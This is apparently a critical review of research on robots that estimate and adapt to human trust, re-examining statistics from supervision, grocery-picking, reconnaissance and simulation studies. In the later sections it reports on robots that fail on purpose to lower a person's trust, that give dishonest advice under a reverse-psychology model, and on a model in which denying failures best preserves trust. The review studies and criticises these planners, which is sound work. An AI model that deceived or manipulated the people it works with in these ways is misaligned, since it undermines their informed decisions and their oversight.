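The printed standard deviation of 4,044.63 is probably wrong and the t-test result correct. A standard deviation is the square root of the summed squared distances from the average, divided by the number of people minus one. The calculation likely left out that division, which for ten people makes the answer exactly three times too large. A third of 4,044.63 is 1,348, and with that figure the t-test gives the printed result of 9.63. This arithmetic is not in the paper, and only the original data could show whether the explanation is right.

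### Trust ratings and the people who were left out

By the last round, average trust was 0.74 with the adaptive robot, 0.55 with the random one and 0.39 with the one that always took the surprising route. One-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, gave p = 0.032 against the random robot and p = 0.0008 against the always-surprising one. A two-tailed test would double the first p-value to 0.064, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

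Trust rose faster with the always-expected robot (d = 1.59 from the first round to the last) than with the adaptive one (d = 0.84), with both rises measured against the spread of people's own changes. Zahedi and colleagues found no significant difference between the two rises (p = 0.149) and conclude that the adaptive robot engenders trust about as well while taking much more efficient routes. But with only 18 and 10 people in the groups, the test could easily have missed a sizable difference. It seems more natural to say that the adaptive robot earned somewhat less trust in exchange for more efficient routes, as its designers intended.

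The exclusions make all these comparisons harder to interpret. The researchers dropped anyone who monitored the robot in three rounds or fewer, reasoning that these people hadn't seen enough of its behavior to judge it. That is understandable, but how often people monitor the robot depends on how much they trust it, and their trust depends on which robot they got. The rule therefore removed people based on something the experiment was supposed to change.

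By the researchers' own monitoring rates, someone who spent all ten rounds at the highest trust level, watching 23% of the time, would have about an 81% chance of exclusion, while someone who stayed at the lowest level would have a chance below 1%. The rule therefore mostly removes people who trusted the robot and got on with their own work, which is the result a trust-building robot is meant to achieve.

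The exclusion rule also affected the groups unequally. Based on the recruited and implied final numbers, it removed 6 of 24 people from the adaptive group and 4 of 17 from the always-surprising group, but 8 of 18 from the always-expected group and 9 of 20 from the random group. If most of the excluded people were highly trusting, the random group lost more of its trusting members than the adaptive group did, which would exaggerate the adaptive robot's lead in trust over the random one. The exclusions probably had the opposite effect on the cost comparison, because highly trusting people in the always-expected group would have spent most of their rounds on errand 4, and including them would have made that robot's cost look even higher.

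### When to ask for help

A robot can also avoid interruptions by handing over the job before the supervisor takes it. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, whose grocery-shelf data appeared in the previous section, built their model of trust for this purpose. When their robot tried by itself, it collected 97% of the easy objects and 75% of the hard ones, which had an obstacle in the way. It could also ask the supervisor to collect the object by steering the arm with a joystick.

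A successful attempt earned the team 3 points and a failed one lost 4. The team got nothing if the supervisor interrupted and 1 point if the robot asked for help. An uninterrupted attempt on a hard object is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average, slightly more than asking for help. An attempt on an easy object is worth 2.79 points, so the robot should always try easy objects.

In the fitted model, high-trust supervisors let the robot try a hard object 94% of the time and low-trust ones 43% of the time. If $b$ is the robot's estimate of the probability that trust is high, trying beats asking when

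$$1.25\,\big[\,0.94\,b + 0.43\,(1-b)\,\big] > 1,$$

which works out to $b$ above about 0.73.

The researchers' planner, which looks ahead over many objects, also produced a threshold of about 0.73. The calculation above considers only one object and ignores any effect on later trust, so the match suggests that planning ahead contributed very little. The researchers describe the robot as building trust when it asks for help, but a robot designed only to avoid being interrupted on the current object would have the same threshold.

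Their estimate of how asking for help affects trust is also weak. In the model, a request for help with a hard object moves a low-trust supervisor to high trust with probability 0.13, but the standard error is 0.17, so the data are consistent with no effect.

### How the robot's estimate changes

The published probabilities are enough to work out what the robot would do. It starts with an 82% estimate that trust is high, so it tries the first hard object. If the supervisor lets it try and it fails, the estimate drops to about 62%, and the robot asks for help with the next hard object. Each request raises the estimate slightly. After two or three requests, the estimate passes 73% and the robot tries again.

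In this example the supervisor did nothing unusual, and the robot asked for help because of its own failure. A simple rule to ask for help with the next three objects after failing on a hard one would produce almost the same behavior without estimating trust. If the supervisor had stopped the first attempt, that alone would have cut the trust estimate from 82% to about 32%. But high-trust supervisors rarely interrupt, and the model initially treats most people as high-trust.

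### The 15-point gap

The researchers tested the policy with 20 new people and excluded the data of two, as they had earlier with inattentive participants. The other 18 worked with both the trust-aware robot and a trust-blind one, in random order, collecting 20 easy and 20 hard objects with each. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the trust-blind one (p = 0.0007).

The researchers calculated that p-value with a test for two separate groups, although the same people used both robots. They should have used a paired test, which compares each person's results across the two robots. This mistake usually makes a result look weaker than it is, so it is not a reason to doubt that the gap exists.

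The trust-blind robot was a stronger baseline than the one in the table-clearing study. It used the strategy that the researchers calculated to be best for a robot with no information about the supervisor's trust. In their earlier data, people had interrupted 18.5% of attempts on hard objects, so an attempt was worth 1.02 points, compared with 1 point for asking for help. The trust-blind robot therefore never asked.

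By the researchers' own numbers, "never ask" barely beat "always ask on hard objects". The two options would have been worth the same if people had interrupted 20% of the time, and at any higher rate the best trust-blind robot would have asked for help with every hard object. Of the two, the researchers tested only "never ask".

The paper doesn't report how much adapting to trust could have gained in this task, but we can estimate it from the payoffs and success rates. A robot that always tried, with a supervisor who never interrupted, would average 20 × 2.79 + 20 × 1.25, or about 81 points, which is the most any robot could expect in this task. The trust-blind robot, interrupted at the rate seen earlier, should average about 76. The trust-aware robot should therefore have gained at most 5 points, but the observed gap was 15.

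Luck accounts for part of the difference. Each failure scores 7 points less than a success, and the number of failures varies a lot. Even for a robot that nobody interrupts, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 15 points, so a median of 84 can exceed the ceiling of 81, which is an average. With 18 people, the average gap between the robots would have a standard error of about 5 points. A true gap of 5 points could therefore appear as 15, but only with unusually good luck for one robot or bad luck for the other.

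It's also possible that the new participants interrupted the trust-blind robot much more than the earlier ones had. To bring its expected score down to 69, they would have had to interrupt on about 47% of hard objects. In that case, the robot's fixed rule was wrong for these people. A robot that always asked for help with hard objects would have had an expected score of about 76 however much people trusted it, closing nearly half the gap. Either way, the 15 points probably overstate the benefit of estimating trust.

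People also rated the trust-aware robot as more trustworthy, at 72.1 against 66.4 on a 100-point scale (p = 0.034). In an earlier version of the paper, both scores were about 21 points lower, with practically the same difference and the same p-value, so the researchers probably changed how they scored the negatively worded questions. The revised version also reports results from participants who received a bonus based on their score, on top of a $10 fee. The trust-aware robot again scored higher and was trusted more. This partly addresses the concern that people take little care when nothing is at stake, but the result comes from the same team, using the same task and the same comparison robot that never asks.

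### A supervisor with a second job

Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, used the grocery robot again but gave its supervisors a second task. While the robot collected objects on one screen, participants had to keep the cursor inside a moving ball on the other for a total of five seconds. Good tracking earned a quarter or half a point per object, depending on the ball's speed.

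People interrupted the robot less often when they also had the tracking task, in 9.5% of cases compared with 17.3% in an earlier experiment without it. The researchers think this was because people had to divide their attention, and use tracking performance as a sign of where a person is looking. Someone who neglects the ball is probably watching the robot closely and is more likely to step in.

They fitted their model to 11 students, who rated their trust from 0 to 10 after each of 60 objects. In the model, trust after each object is 0.92 times the old trust plus an amount that depends on what happened:

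$$T_{t+1} = 0.92\,T_t + B_e$$

For a hard object, $B_e$ is 0.78 if the robot succeeds, −0.43 if it fails, 0.52 if it asks for help and −0.12 if the supervisor interrupts. A person whose trust is 6 therefore moves to about 6.3 after a success and 5.1 after a failure, and stays at about 6.0 if the robot asks for help.

The researchers conclude that asking for help can repair and increase trust. By their numbers, trust after a request for help is 0.92 times the old trust plus 0.52, which is an increase only for people whose trust was below 6.5. Average ratings in the experiment were mostly around 7, so asking for help left a typical participant's trust roughly steady, though slightly lower. It was still much better for trust than a failure.

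The resulting robot always tries easy objects. With a hard object, it asks for help if the person's engagement with the tracking task is below 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Otherwise, its decision depends on trust, and the better the person is tracking, the less trust it needs to try by itself. During the test, the robot estimated trust from people's interruptions and tracking scores, without using their ratings.

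Only five people took part, and each collected 30 objects with the adaptive robot and 30 with a robot that ignored trust and always attempted the task. The median score was 65.75 with the adaptive robot and 57 with the other. Participants interrupted the adaptive robot 16 times in total and the other 23 times. The researchers report no significance test, and with five people, each median is one person's score.

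The reduction in interruptions can't explain most of the gain. The five people made seven fewer interruptions in total, or 1.4 each. An interruption on a hard object loses 1.25 points on average from the collection task and at most half a point from the tracking task, so the reduction was worth about 2.5 points per person, but the medians differ by 8.75. People may also have tracked the ball a little better when the robot asked for help, because a waiting robot doesn't need watching. But the whole tracking task was worth only 11.25 points, and in the researchers' model a request affects tracking by a few percent. Most of the remaining gain probably came from luck in how often the robot failed.

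The design also cannot separate the effect of trust from that of engagement, because the adaptive robot responded to both and the other robot responded to neither. A larger study with the same design could confirm the gain, but it would not show whether the trust estimate contributed or whether it would be enough to notice that the person had stopped following the ball.

### Slowing down when trust falls

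In the experiments so far, robots had a few separate jobs to hand over or keep. Xu's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (McGill University, 2016), studied continuous control instead. Its robots used a camera to follow a visible boundary, such as a coastline or the edge of a road, and a supervisor could take over the steering at any moment. Xu worried that a supervisor who lost trust would gradually stop delegating and end up driving the robot by hand.

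Xu's model estimates trust every few seconds from the robot's performance, the supervisor's takeovers, and occasional button presses reporting a gain or loss of trust. Xu fitted the model separately to each of 21 people using five practice sessions per person, then used five more to test how well it predicted their trust ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The typical error was 0.16 when the model updated every three seconds and 0.12 when it updated once per session. The predictions correlated significantly with the ratings for only a third of the participants, although having just five ratings per person makes a correlation hard to detect.

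An older model fitted to everyone at once had a typical error of 0.14, nearly as low as that of the best personalized version. But it used an outside measure of the robot's performance, which a robot at work usually lacks. Still, the result suggests that people's trust in a robot can be estimated fairly well from how it has performed. The grocery robot's estimate, which changed mainly in response to its own failures, is consistent with this.

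When trust falls, Xu's robot becomes more cautious. It compares its latest estimate with the highest one in the past 15 seconds, and if the drop exceeds a threshold based on that person's earlier behavior, it slows down and smooths its steering:

$$\bar{s}_k = a\,\bar{s}_{k-1} + (1-a)\,s_k$$

Here $s_k$ is the steering command the robot would normally give and $\bar{s}_k$ is the one it actually uses. If $a$ is 0.8, each new command moves the steering only a fifth of the way to $s_k$. Once trust has recovered by a set amount, the robot steers normally again. Xu intended the slower motion to look like hesitation and prompt the supervisor to help.

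Xu tested this in a user study with a simulated drone and in a field trial with a self-driving electric vehicle that carried its supervisor as a passenger. Both experiments compared versions of the robot on objective measures and people's own judgments, and Xu reported gains in efficiency. These are the only supervision experiments in this report that moved from a screen to a real vehicle.

Slowing down can help for reasons unrelated to trust. It gives the robot and the supervisor more time to react, and the smoothing removes jerks caused by blurry camera images. Supervisors tend to lose trust when the robot loses track of the boundary, so a robot that slowed down whenever its vision was unreliable would often slow down at the same times. Comparing the trust-adapting robot with one like that would show whether estimating the supervisor's trust adds any benefit.

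## Reconnaissance missions: higher trust without a clear gain in performance

In the previous experiments, supervisors watched a robot work and could stop it. In simulated reconnaissance missions, the person does the work and the robot only gives advice, usually about whether to take protection into a building where gunmen may be hiding. Trust can therefore affect the mission only by changing how often people follow the advice. In one set of these experiments, people trusted a robot that learned each person's priorities far more than robots that did not, but the teams' scores did not clearly improve.

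### The mission and the three robots

*Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) used a video game in which a soldier searches 40 sites in a town. A drone scans each site and reports the chance that a threat is inside. A recommender program, which the researchers call the robot, then advises the player either to send in an armored vehicle or to enter without one. The vehicle takes about 15 seconds to deploy, and a player who meets a threat without it loses 5 points of health. The player makes the final choice, then rates their trust in the recommender on a slider from 0 to 100 with the mission clock stopped.

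Players differ in how much they care about health compared with time. The robot represents this with a weight $w$ on health, between 0 and 1, which leaves $1-w$ for time. The researchers compared three versions of the robot:

- The non-learner uses one fixed weight for everyone and treats the player as if they shared it.
- The non-adaptive learner estimates the player's weight and uses it to predict their trust and choices, but its advice still follows its own fixed weight.
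- The adaptive learner estimates the player's weight and bases its advice on it.

All three contain a model of trust and differ in whether the robot adopts the player's priorities. The experiments therefore don't compare a robot that models trust with one that doesn't, but they do test whether a robot that people trust more also gets better results.

### Learning priorities from what people do

In the robot's model, trust $t$ lies between 0 and 1. It rises when the recommended action turns out at least as good as the alternative, judged by the weight the robot attributes to the player, and falls when it turns out worse. The chance that the player follows a recommendation is

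$$P(\text{follow}) = t + (1-t)\,q,$$

where $q$ is the chance that the player would have picked the same action without advice. The researchers chose this rule partly because an earlier simulation of theirs, with people who respond to reverse psychology, had produced a robot that manipulated trust.

The robot learns more about a player from a refusal than from an agreement. Suppose trust is 0.7 and the robot advises going in without the vehicle. A player who cares mostly about speed might have a $q$ of 0.8 and would refuse 6% of the time. A cautious player with a $q$ of 0.1 would refuse 27% of the time. A refusal therefore multiplies the odds that the player is the cautious one by 4.5, while an agreement multiplies the odds that the player is the fast one by only about 1.3.

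### Results with a good and a poor starting guess

The 2023 study was a pilot with 12 engineering students, who each played one mission with every version. The robot started with no information about their priorities. Players trusted the adaptive learner most on Muir's questionnaire and followed its advice most often. The paper's conclusion mentions an improvement in performance, but the results cover only trust and agreement.

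In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), Bhat and Shi, again with Lyons and Yang, ran two larger experiments on the same game and also measured performance. Before each mission, players used a slider to show how much they valued health relative to time. The researchers used that weight to combine the percentages of health and time left at the end.

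In Experiment 1, with 30 students, the robot's starting guess came from an earlier study of similar people, who mostly put health first. In Experiment 2, with 24 students, the robot started by treating every weight as equally likely.

| | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1 (good guess)** | | | |
| Average trust, 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
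| Recommendations followed, of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **Experiment 2 (poor guess)** | | | |
| Average trust, 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

When the starting guess was good, adapting did not raise trust. Performance was lowest with the adaptive learner, but not significantly (p = 0.136). The only significant difference was that players were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner in future than on the non-learner. Bhat and Shi suggest that even its small adjustments may have made it harder to predict.

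When the starting guess was poor, players trusted the adaptive learner much more. They also followed it more often, were more willing to rely on it, and reported less workload and frustration. They thought they had performed better too, but their measured performance did not differ significantly.

In Experiment 2, the adaptive learner beat the non-learner by about d = 1.15 on trust and d = 0.33 on performance, measured against the spread of scores within each condition. A performance gain of that size would be worth having, but a study would need roughly 75 people to detect it reliably, assuming a moderate correlation between each person's scores. So the data don't support Bhat and Shi's statement that performance stayed the same, but they don't support a gain either, since the adaptive learner performed worse in Experiment 1 by nearly as much (d = −0.29).

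The performance score is also noisy because it depends on where players set the slider. A player who finishes with 80% of their health and 30% of the time left scores 70 with a health weight of 0.8, but 55 with a weight of 0.5.

### Why the starting guess mattered

If the robot starts by treating every weight as equally likely, its average guess is 0.5. In the pilot, the researchers gave the two non-adapting robots this weight for the whole mission, and they appear to have done the same in Experiment 2.

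A weight of 0.5 sounds neutral, but Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, show in simulation that it leads to risky advice. Their simulation assigns a cost of 10 to an injury and 10 to deploying the vehicle. If the chance of a threat is $p$, the vehicle is worth using when

$$10\,w\,p > 10\,(1-w), \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{1-w}{w}.$$

A player who gives health a weight of 0.7 wants the vehicle whenever the chance of a threat is above 43%. At a weight of 0.5 the threshold is 100%, so a robot that considers only the current site never recommends the vehicle. Most players gave health a weight above 0.5, and 23 of the 40 sites in Experiment 2 held threats.

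The relative sizes of the health and time penalties may have made this worse. Players had 25 minutes, so a 15-second deployment used 1% of the time, while an injury took 5% of their health if health started at 100. Under the researchers' performance score, a player who values health and time equally should use the vehicle whenever the chance of a threat is above 20%. If the robots in the experiment used the simulation's penalties, their advice was too risky even for a player who weighed health against time exactly as the robots did.

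The non-learner's trust model would then have failed too. With a weight of 0.5, an unprotected injury and an unneeded deployment carry the same penalty, and a tie counts as a success. The model would have recorded a success each time the non-learner's advice got the soldier shot, so it could not have predicted a loss of trust, but trust had fallen to 0.33 by the end of the mission.

The non-adaptive learner should have estimated trust better than the non-learner, because it judged its advice by the priorities it had learned for each player. Yet trust and agreement were almost the same for both robots. This is the closest these experiments come to testing the value of a better trust estimate, and the estimate made little difference when the robot kept giving advice people didn't want.

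Experiment 1 compared the adaptive learner with a non-learner that was close to the best fixed policy, because its weight was based on data from similar people. Players trusted and followed the two equally. In Experiment 2, adaptation raised agreement to about the level that a good default had reached from the start, although the two experiments had different participants. Bhat and Shi argue that designers often lack such data and that real users vary more than students at one university. This is a fair argument for adapting to the individual, but nobody has tested it in this game with a more varied group.

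### More agreement without better decisions

Bhat and colleagues explain in the 2024 chapter that following seven more recommendations per mission didn't change the result because players made similar choices with all three robots. Players could see the drone's threat reading and the average search times with and without the vehicle, which was usually enough to decide without help. The adaptive learner's advice moved closer to what they were going to do anyway.

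Players may well have been right to trust it more, since its advice was better by their own standards. Lower workload and frustration are also benefits, and they might improve results in a longer mission or one with a second task, but the experiments tested neither.

The score also can't show whether adopting a player's priorities did harm, because it is based on those same priorities. A player who cares too little about the soldier's health can still score well. The 2024 chapter acknowledges that a person's own values may not be the best ones for the team's task.

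Some of these results come from the same people. The chapter and Experiment 2 cover the same 24 participants, and the pilot's 12 may be among them, because the pilot paper reports that the team was still collecting data. The evidence for the trust gain may therefore come from a single group of 24 students.

### An aid that changes how much it shows

Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, studied an aid that adapts the amount of information it gives with its advice. In their game, people searched 15 buildings per mission, half of which held gunmen. Searching a building took 3 seconds in light armor and 7 in heavy armor, but meeting gunmen in light armor added a 20-second penalty. The aid recommended light or heavy armor and was right 70% of the time. Of its three displays, the low one showed only its finding and recommendation, the medium one added a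 bar with the sensor's danger reading, and the high one also included seven thermal images from inside the building.

The researchers fitted a model to data from 196 online participants who had used all three displays. The model treats trust and workload as hidden states, each either low or high, and infers trust from whether the person follows the advice and workload from how quickly they respond. In the fitted model, a person with high trust follows the advice about 98% of the time and one with low trust rejects it more than 99% of the time, so "trust" in this model is nearly the same as reliance.

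The adaptive aid chooses a display using its estimates of both states, its current recommendation and whether its last one was right. It maximizes a combined reward,

$$R = \zeta\,R_{\text{decision}} + (1-\zeta)\,R_{\text{response}},$$

where both rewards are negative and count seconds. $R_{\text{decision}}$ covers search time and injuries, and $R_{\text{response}}$ covers the time the person takes to decide. With $\zeta$ at 0.5, a second lost either way counts the same. At 0.91, a second lost through the armor choice counts about ten times as much as a second of thinking, and at 0.95 about 19 times.

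Akash and colleagues tested these settings in two online studies, where each participant played three missions in random order. After exclusions, one study had 100 participants, who used the always-high display and the adaptive aid with $\zeta$ at 0.5 and 0.95. The other had 97, who used the always-medium and always-high displays and the adaptive aid with $\zeta$ at 0.91.

Participants made the best decisions with the fixed high display, followed by medium and then low. They responded faster with the low and medium displays than with the high one. Results with the adaptive aid fell between those of the fixed low and high displays on both measures, and moved closer to those of the high display as $\zeta$ increased. At $\zeta = 0.91$, the adaptive aid led to better decisions than the fixed medium display but slower responses.

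Akash and colleagues present this as a way for designers to choose a balance between accuracy and speed. That's a reasonable use, but a result between those of two fixed displays doesn't show that estimating trust helped. An aid that showed the thermal images in randomly chosen buildings would probably also produce a result between the two. To show a benefit, the adaptive aid would have to lead to better decisions than the random one at the same speed.

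Since both rewards are in seconds and participants' goal was to search as fast as possible, the natural overall score is their sum, but the researchers report the two separately. The version with $\zeta$ at 0.5 was designed to minimize the sum and never showed the thermal images, because in the model they took too long to read. The most obvious comparison is with the fixed medium display, but no participant used both.

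### When extra trust can improve the result

Raising trust can be pointless in this game because of its payoffs. When the aid recommends light armor, there is a 30% chance that it has missed gunmen, so following it takes 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds on average. Heavy armor always takes 7 seconds. Someone who follows every recommendation averages 8 seconds per building, one second more than someone who always wears heavy armor. The aid can help only if people have extra information, such as the thermal images, to tell when light armor is safe.

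Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, put the general point into a model. People follow their own judgment when they are confident. When they are unsure, they accept the AI's answer with probability $r$, which is higher the more often the AI agrees with them in the cases where they are confident. If $a_h$ and $a_m$ are the accuracies of the person and the AI in the unsure cases, the team's accuracy there is

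$$a_h + r\,(a_m - a_h).$$

Raising $r$ from 0.4 to 0.6 adds 2 percentage points to accuracy if the AI is 10 points more accurate than the person, and nothing if they are equally accurate. If the person is unsure in only 30% of cases, the 2-point gain shrinks to 0.6 points overall. In the 40-site mission, where players could usually decide for themselves, the gap was probably small.

In the model, an AI trained to earn trust by matching people's confident answers may also repeat their mistakes and be less useful when they are unsure. Amin and colleagues propose switching between a model trained to agree with people and one trained to cover their weak spots, but they tested this with the same formula for how people behave and did not observe new decisions.

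A simulation in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Using a decision rule to calibrate trust raised the team's accuracy by about 2.6 points with a strong AI and by almost nothing with a weak one.

A perfect aid can also leave no room for improvement, which is called a ceiling effect. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, analyzed data from 202 people who searched buildings with a simulated robot. The robot was either always right or had a faulty camera that missed gunmen. When it was always right, adding explanations made no significant difference to trust or mission success.

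With the faulty robot, people who got no explanation succeeded in 52% of missions. Those who saw the robot's confidence in each judgment succeeded in 97%, and rated their trust in its ability at 6.15 out of 7, compared with 4.31 for those who got no explanation. Reports from its camera and chemical sensor alone did not help, with 43% success, because people couldn't tell what to do when the camera found nothing. Adding reports from its microphone, which could pick up suspicious conversations, raised success to 94%. These explanations did not adapt to anyone's trust, but the results show that trust and performance can rise together when the system gives people information they need to make a decision.

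Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, found that an adaptive robot improved both trust and performance. Players steered the robot across a grid representing a frozen lake, avoiding holes and slippery squares. Fog hid parts of the map from the player, and both player and robot sometimes misjudged which squares were slippery. The robot could block a move or make a different one, with or without an explanation.

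In a preliminary study with 29 people, the robot followed a fixed rule for when to step in, and only how it stepped in varied. Teams scored highest when it took control, but most people ranked that version last. They preferred the robot that blocked a move and explained why, although explanations didn't improve scores.

The adaptive robot estimated how likely each person was to comply, and planned when and how to step in. Among 25 new people, it produced higher scores (p < 0.001) and higher trust ratings than the fixed rule, and 68% liked it best. This fits Amin and colleagues' formula, because the robot could see dangers that the player could not. But the adaptive robot also searched further ahead than the fixed rule, which alone might have raised scores. Natarajan and colleagues built a version that planned ahead without estimating compliance, but tested it only with simulated players.

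## Results from simulated people

Many of the gains that researchers report for trust-aware adaptation come from tests in which a program plays the human. On the frozen lake, for example, the robot that planned ahead without estimating compliance played only with simulated people. Testing it with real people could have shown whether the estimate helped.

The program that simulates people uses the same kind of trust model that the robots use for planning. If the model gives a person an 86% chance of letting a robot lift a glass, the program chooses at random so that the simulated person lets the robot continue about 86 times out of 100. After thousands of runs, the average scores show which plan would be best if people followed the model. More runs reduce the effect of luck on these averages but don't correct errors in the model.

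### A robot that fails on purpose

In one simulation by Chen and colleagues, the table-clearing robot had a 90% chance of dropping the wine glass and could also fail on purpose with any object. The researchers cut the reward for clearing a bottle from 1 point to 0.3.

Under these rules, the best plan is for the robot to start with the can. If the person lets the robot take it, the robot infers that the person trusts it too much. It then deliberately fails with the bottles so that the person will trust it less and stop it from taking the glass. If the person stops the robot from taking the can, trust is already low and the robot doesn't need to fail on purpose.

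Deliberate failure works because of the payoffs. Letting the robot try the glass is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, while an intervention is worth zero. Failing with three bottles gives up 0.9 points, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that the person lets the robot try the glass by more than about 12 percentage points. The lower reward for bottles makes deliberate failure much more attractive, since the chance would have to fall by 38 percentage points if bottles were still worth 1 point each.

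This plan averaged −1.36 points, against −1.65 for the plan that maximized trust. The difference is statistically significant (F(1,19998) = 18.04), but the effect size is only about d = 0.06, calculated from the F statistic. An experiment with people would need more than 4,000 participants per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small.

Chen and colleagues did not test this plan on people. They used the same learned model to choose the plan, simulate the person and compute the score, so the test is circular. Suppose real people don't lose trust over a dropped bottle because it doesn't break. The planner would still predict that the failures lower trust, and the simulated people would still lose it. The simulation would then show a gain, while real teams would lose 0.9 points with no benefit.

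The model also leaves out some things people might do. Chen and colleagues assume that people don't expect the robot to deceive them, and the simulated people can only step in or let the robot continue. A real person might decide after three dropped bottles that the robot is broken and switch it off. Telling the person that the robot is bad with glasses would also be simpler. The researchers point out that their robot arm can't speak, but a printed sign could give the person that information.

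Zhang and Soh's experiment with human participants gives some support for deliberate failure. A robot that failed with the scissors on purpose, to warn people about the knife, scored better than one that gave no warning. But nobody has compared deliberate failure with simply telling people.

### The Mars rover

Zahedi and Sreedharan applied their planner to an imaginary rover that collects soil, rock and metal samples on Mars under an astronaut's supervision. The astronaut doesn't know that the rover can carry several samples at once, and wrongly believes that it must send its soil and metal data before taking a photograph. The astronaut therefore expects longer plans than necessary.

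The astronaut's trust moves between four levels by the same rules as in the researchers' experiment with people. From the lowest level to the highest, the astronaut watches the rover 100%, 74%, 49% and 24% of the time. The best policy follows the expected plan at the three lower levels and the lower-cost, surprising plan at the top one. Starting from the lowest level, its expected total cost is 179.34, compared with 415.89 for always following the expected plan. Later errands count for less in both totals.

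The researchers calculated both numbers from the planner's own equations, without running a rover. The best policy could not do worse than always following the expected plan, because that was one of the policies the planner could choose. The size of the gap depends on the costs and watching rates the researchers put in.

In this model, a rover that followed a fixed rule based on counting errands and interruptions would behave exactly like the one that tracks trust, and would also score −179.34. Three expected plans always raise trust from the bottom level to the top. The rover can then use the surprising but more efficient plan until the astronaut catches it, after which one expected plan restores the lost trust. An astronaut who sees a surprising plan always stops it, so the rover can tell when it has been caught.

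The experiment with people provides a check on part of the model. With the watching rates measured in that experiment, the equations predict a long-run average trust of about 0.73 for the adaptive robot and 0.80 for the robot that chose its plans at random, though the paper doesn't report this calculation. The random robot should earn more trust because it uses the expected plan half the time even with people who already trust it.

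In the experiment, average trust in the last round was 0.74 with the adaptive robot and 0.55 with the random one. The model predicted trust in the adaptive robot almost exactly, but it overestimated trust in the random robot so much that it ranked the random robot higher. Part of this error may be due to the researchers excluding nearly half of the random robot's group.

### A robot that learns to give bad advice

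A planner that relies on its model of people can also find undesirable strategies. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a person searching 15 sites for threats. A robot scans each site and advises the person whether to put on protective gear, which takes time. If there is a threat, going in without gear scores 49 points lower than wearing it. If there is no threat, wearing gear scores 44 points lower than going without.

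The person's trust is a fraction built from good and bad experiences:

$$t = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Correct advice adds 10 to $\alpha$ and wrong advice adds 20 to $\beta$. A person with $\alpha = 100$ and $\beta = 50$ has a trust of 0.67, which rises to 0.69 after correct advice and falls to 0.59 after wrong advice.

The person follows the advice with probability $t$. The rest of the time, the simulated person obeys one of two rules. Under the "reverse psychology" rule, they do the opposite of what the robot recommends. Under the "disuse" rule, they ignore the robot and use their own judgment, putting on the gear with a probability $e$ equal to their own rough estimate of the danger. The chance that the person wears the gear is then:

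| Robot's advice | Reverse psychology | Disuse |
|---|---|---|
| Wear the gear | $t$ | $t + (1-t)\,e$ |
| Don't wear the gear | $1-t$ | $(1-t)\,e$ |

Under reverse psychology, if trust is 0.2 and the robot has detected a threat, honest advice gets the person to put on the gear 20% of the time and dishonest advice 80% of the time, so the robot lies. The bad advice lowers trust further, which makes the person even more likely to do the opposite of what the robot advises at the next site. A trust of 0.2 is therefore about as useful to the robot as 0.8. The robot sometimes starts lying even when trust is slightly above 0.5, because wrong advice lowers trust faster than correct advice raises it.

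Under disuse, honest advice makes the person at least as likely to do what the robot wants as dishonest advice would, so the robot doesn't manipulate anyone. The manipulation therefore comes from the assumption that distrustful people do the opposite of what they are told. Guo and colleagues support that assumption with psychological research on how people treat each other, not with data on people and robots.

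### Paying the robot to be trusted

Their remedy is a bonus each time the robot's advice turns out to be right:

$$\lambda(k) = \frac{80}{1+e^{0.5k}}$$

Here $k$ is the site number. The bonus is worth about 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and almost nothing at the last. With the bonus, the robot gives honest advice in most situations while several sites remain, but it still manipulates a distrustful person at the last site.

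Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, later designed a bonus with a limit on how much task performance it can cost. They assign a value $\Phi$ to each state of the mission, including the person's trust, and pay the robot $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. When these payments are added up over $N$ rounds, everything in the middle cancels:

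$$\text{total bonus} = \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_{\text{end}}) - \Phi(s_{\text{start}})$$

Every plan starts from the same state, so only the value of the final state can change the robot's choice. Designers can therefore cap the loss in task performance by limiting the value assigned to final trust. The researchers proved that this cap holds and tested the bonus in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. The proof assumes that people behave as modeled, so the loss could be larger with a real person.

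A bonus for trust also discourages manipulation only when honesty is the best way to earn trust. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), a model fitted to people working with delivery robots indicates that denying a failure is the most effective way to prevent a loss of trust. A planner rewarded for trust would therefore have a reason to deny its failures if it could. The researchers plan to build a trust-managing policy from this model and test it on people.

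### When the model of people is wrong

Guo and colleagues also tested the robot with simulated people who followed a different rule from the one it assumed. The results below are for an accurate robot and a person whose trust starts at 0.33. Each score is an average over 10,000 missions and counts injuries and lost time, so closer to zero is better.

| Robot's assumption and reward | Person does the opposite | Person uses own judgment | Final trust |
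|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse psychology, task reward only | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
| Reverse psychology, with trust bonus | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
| Disuse, task reward only | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |

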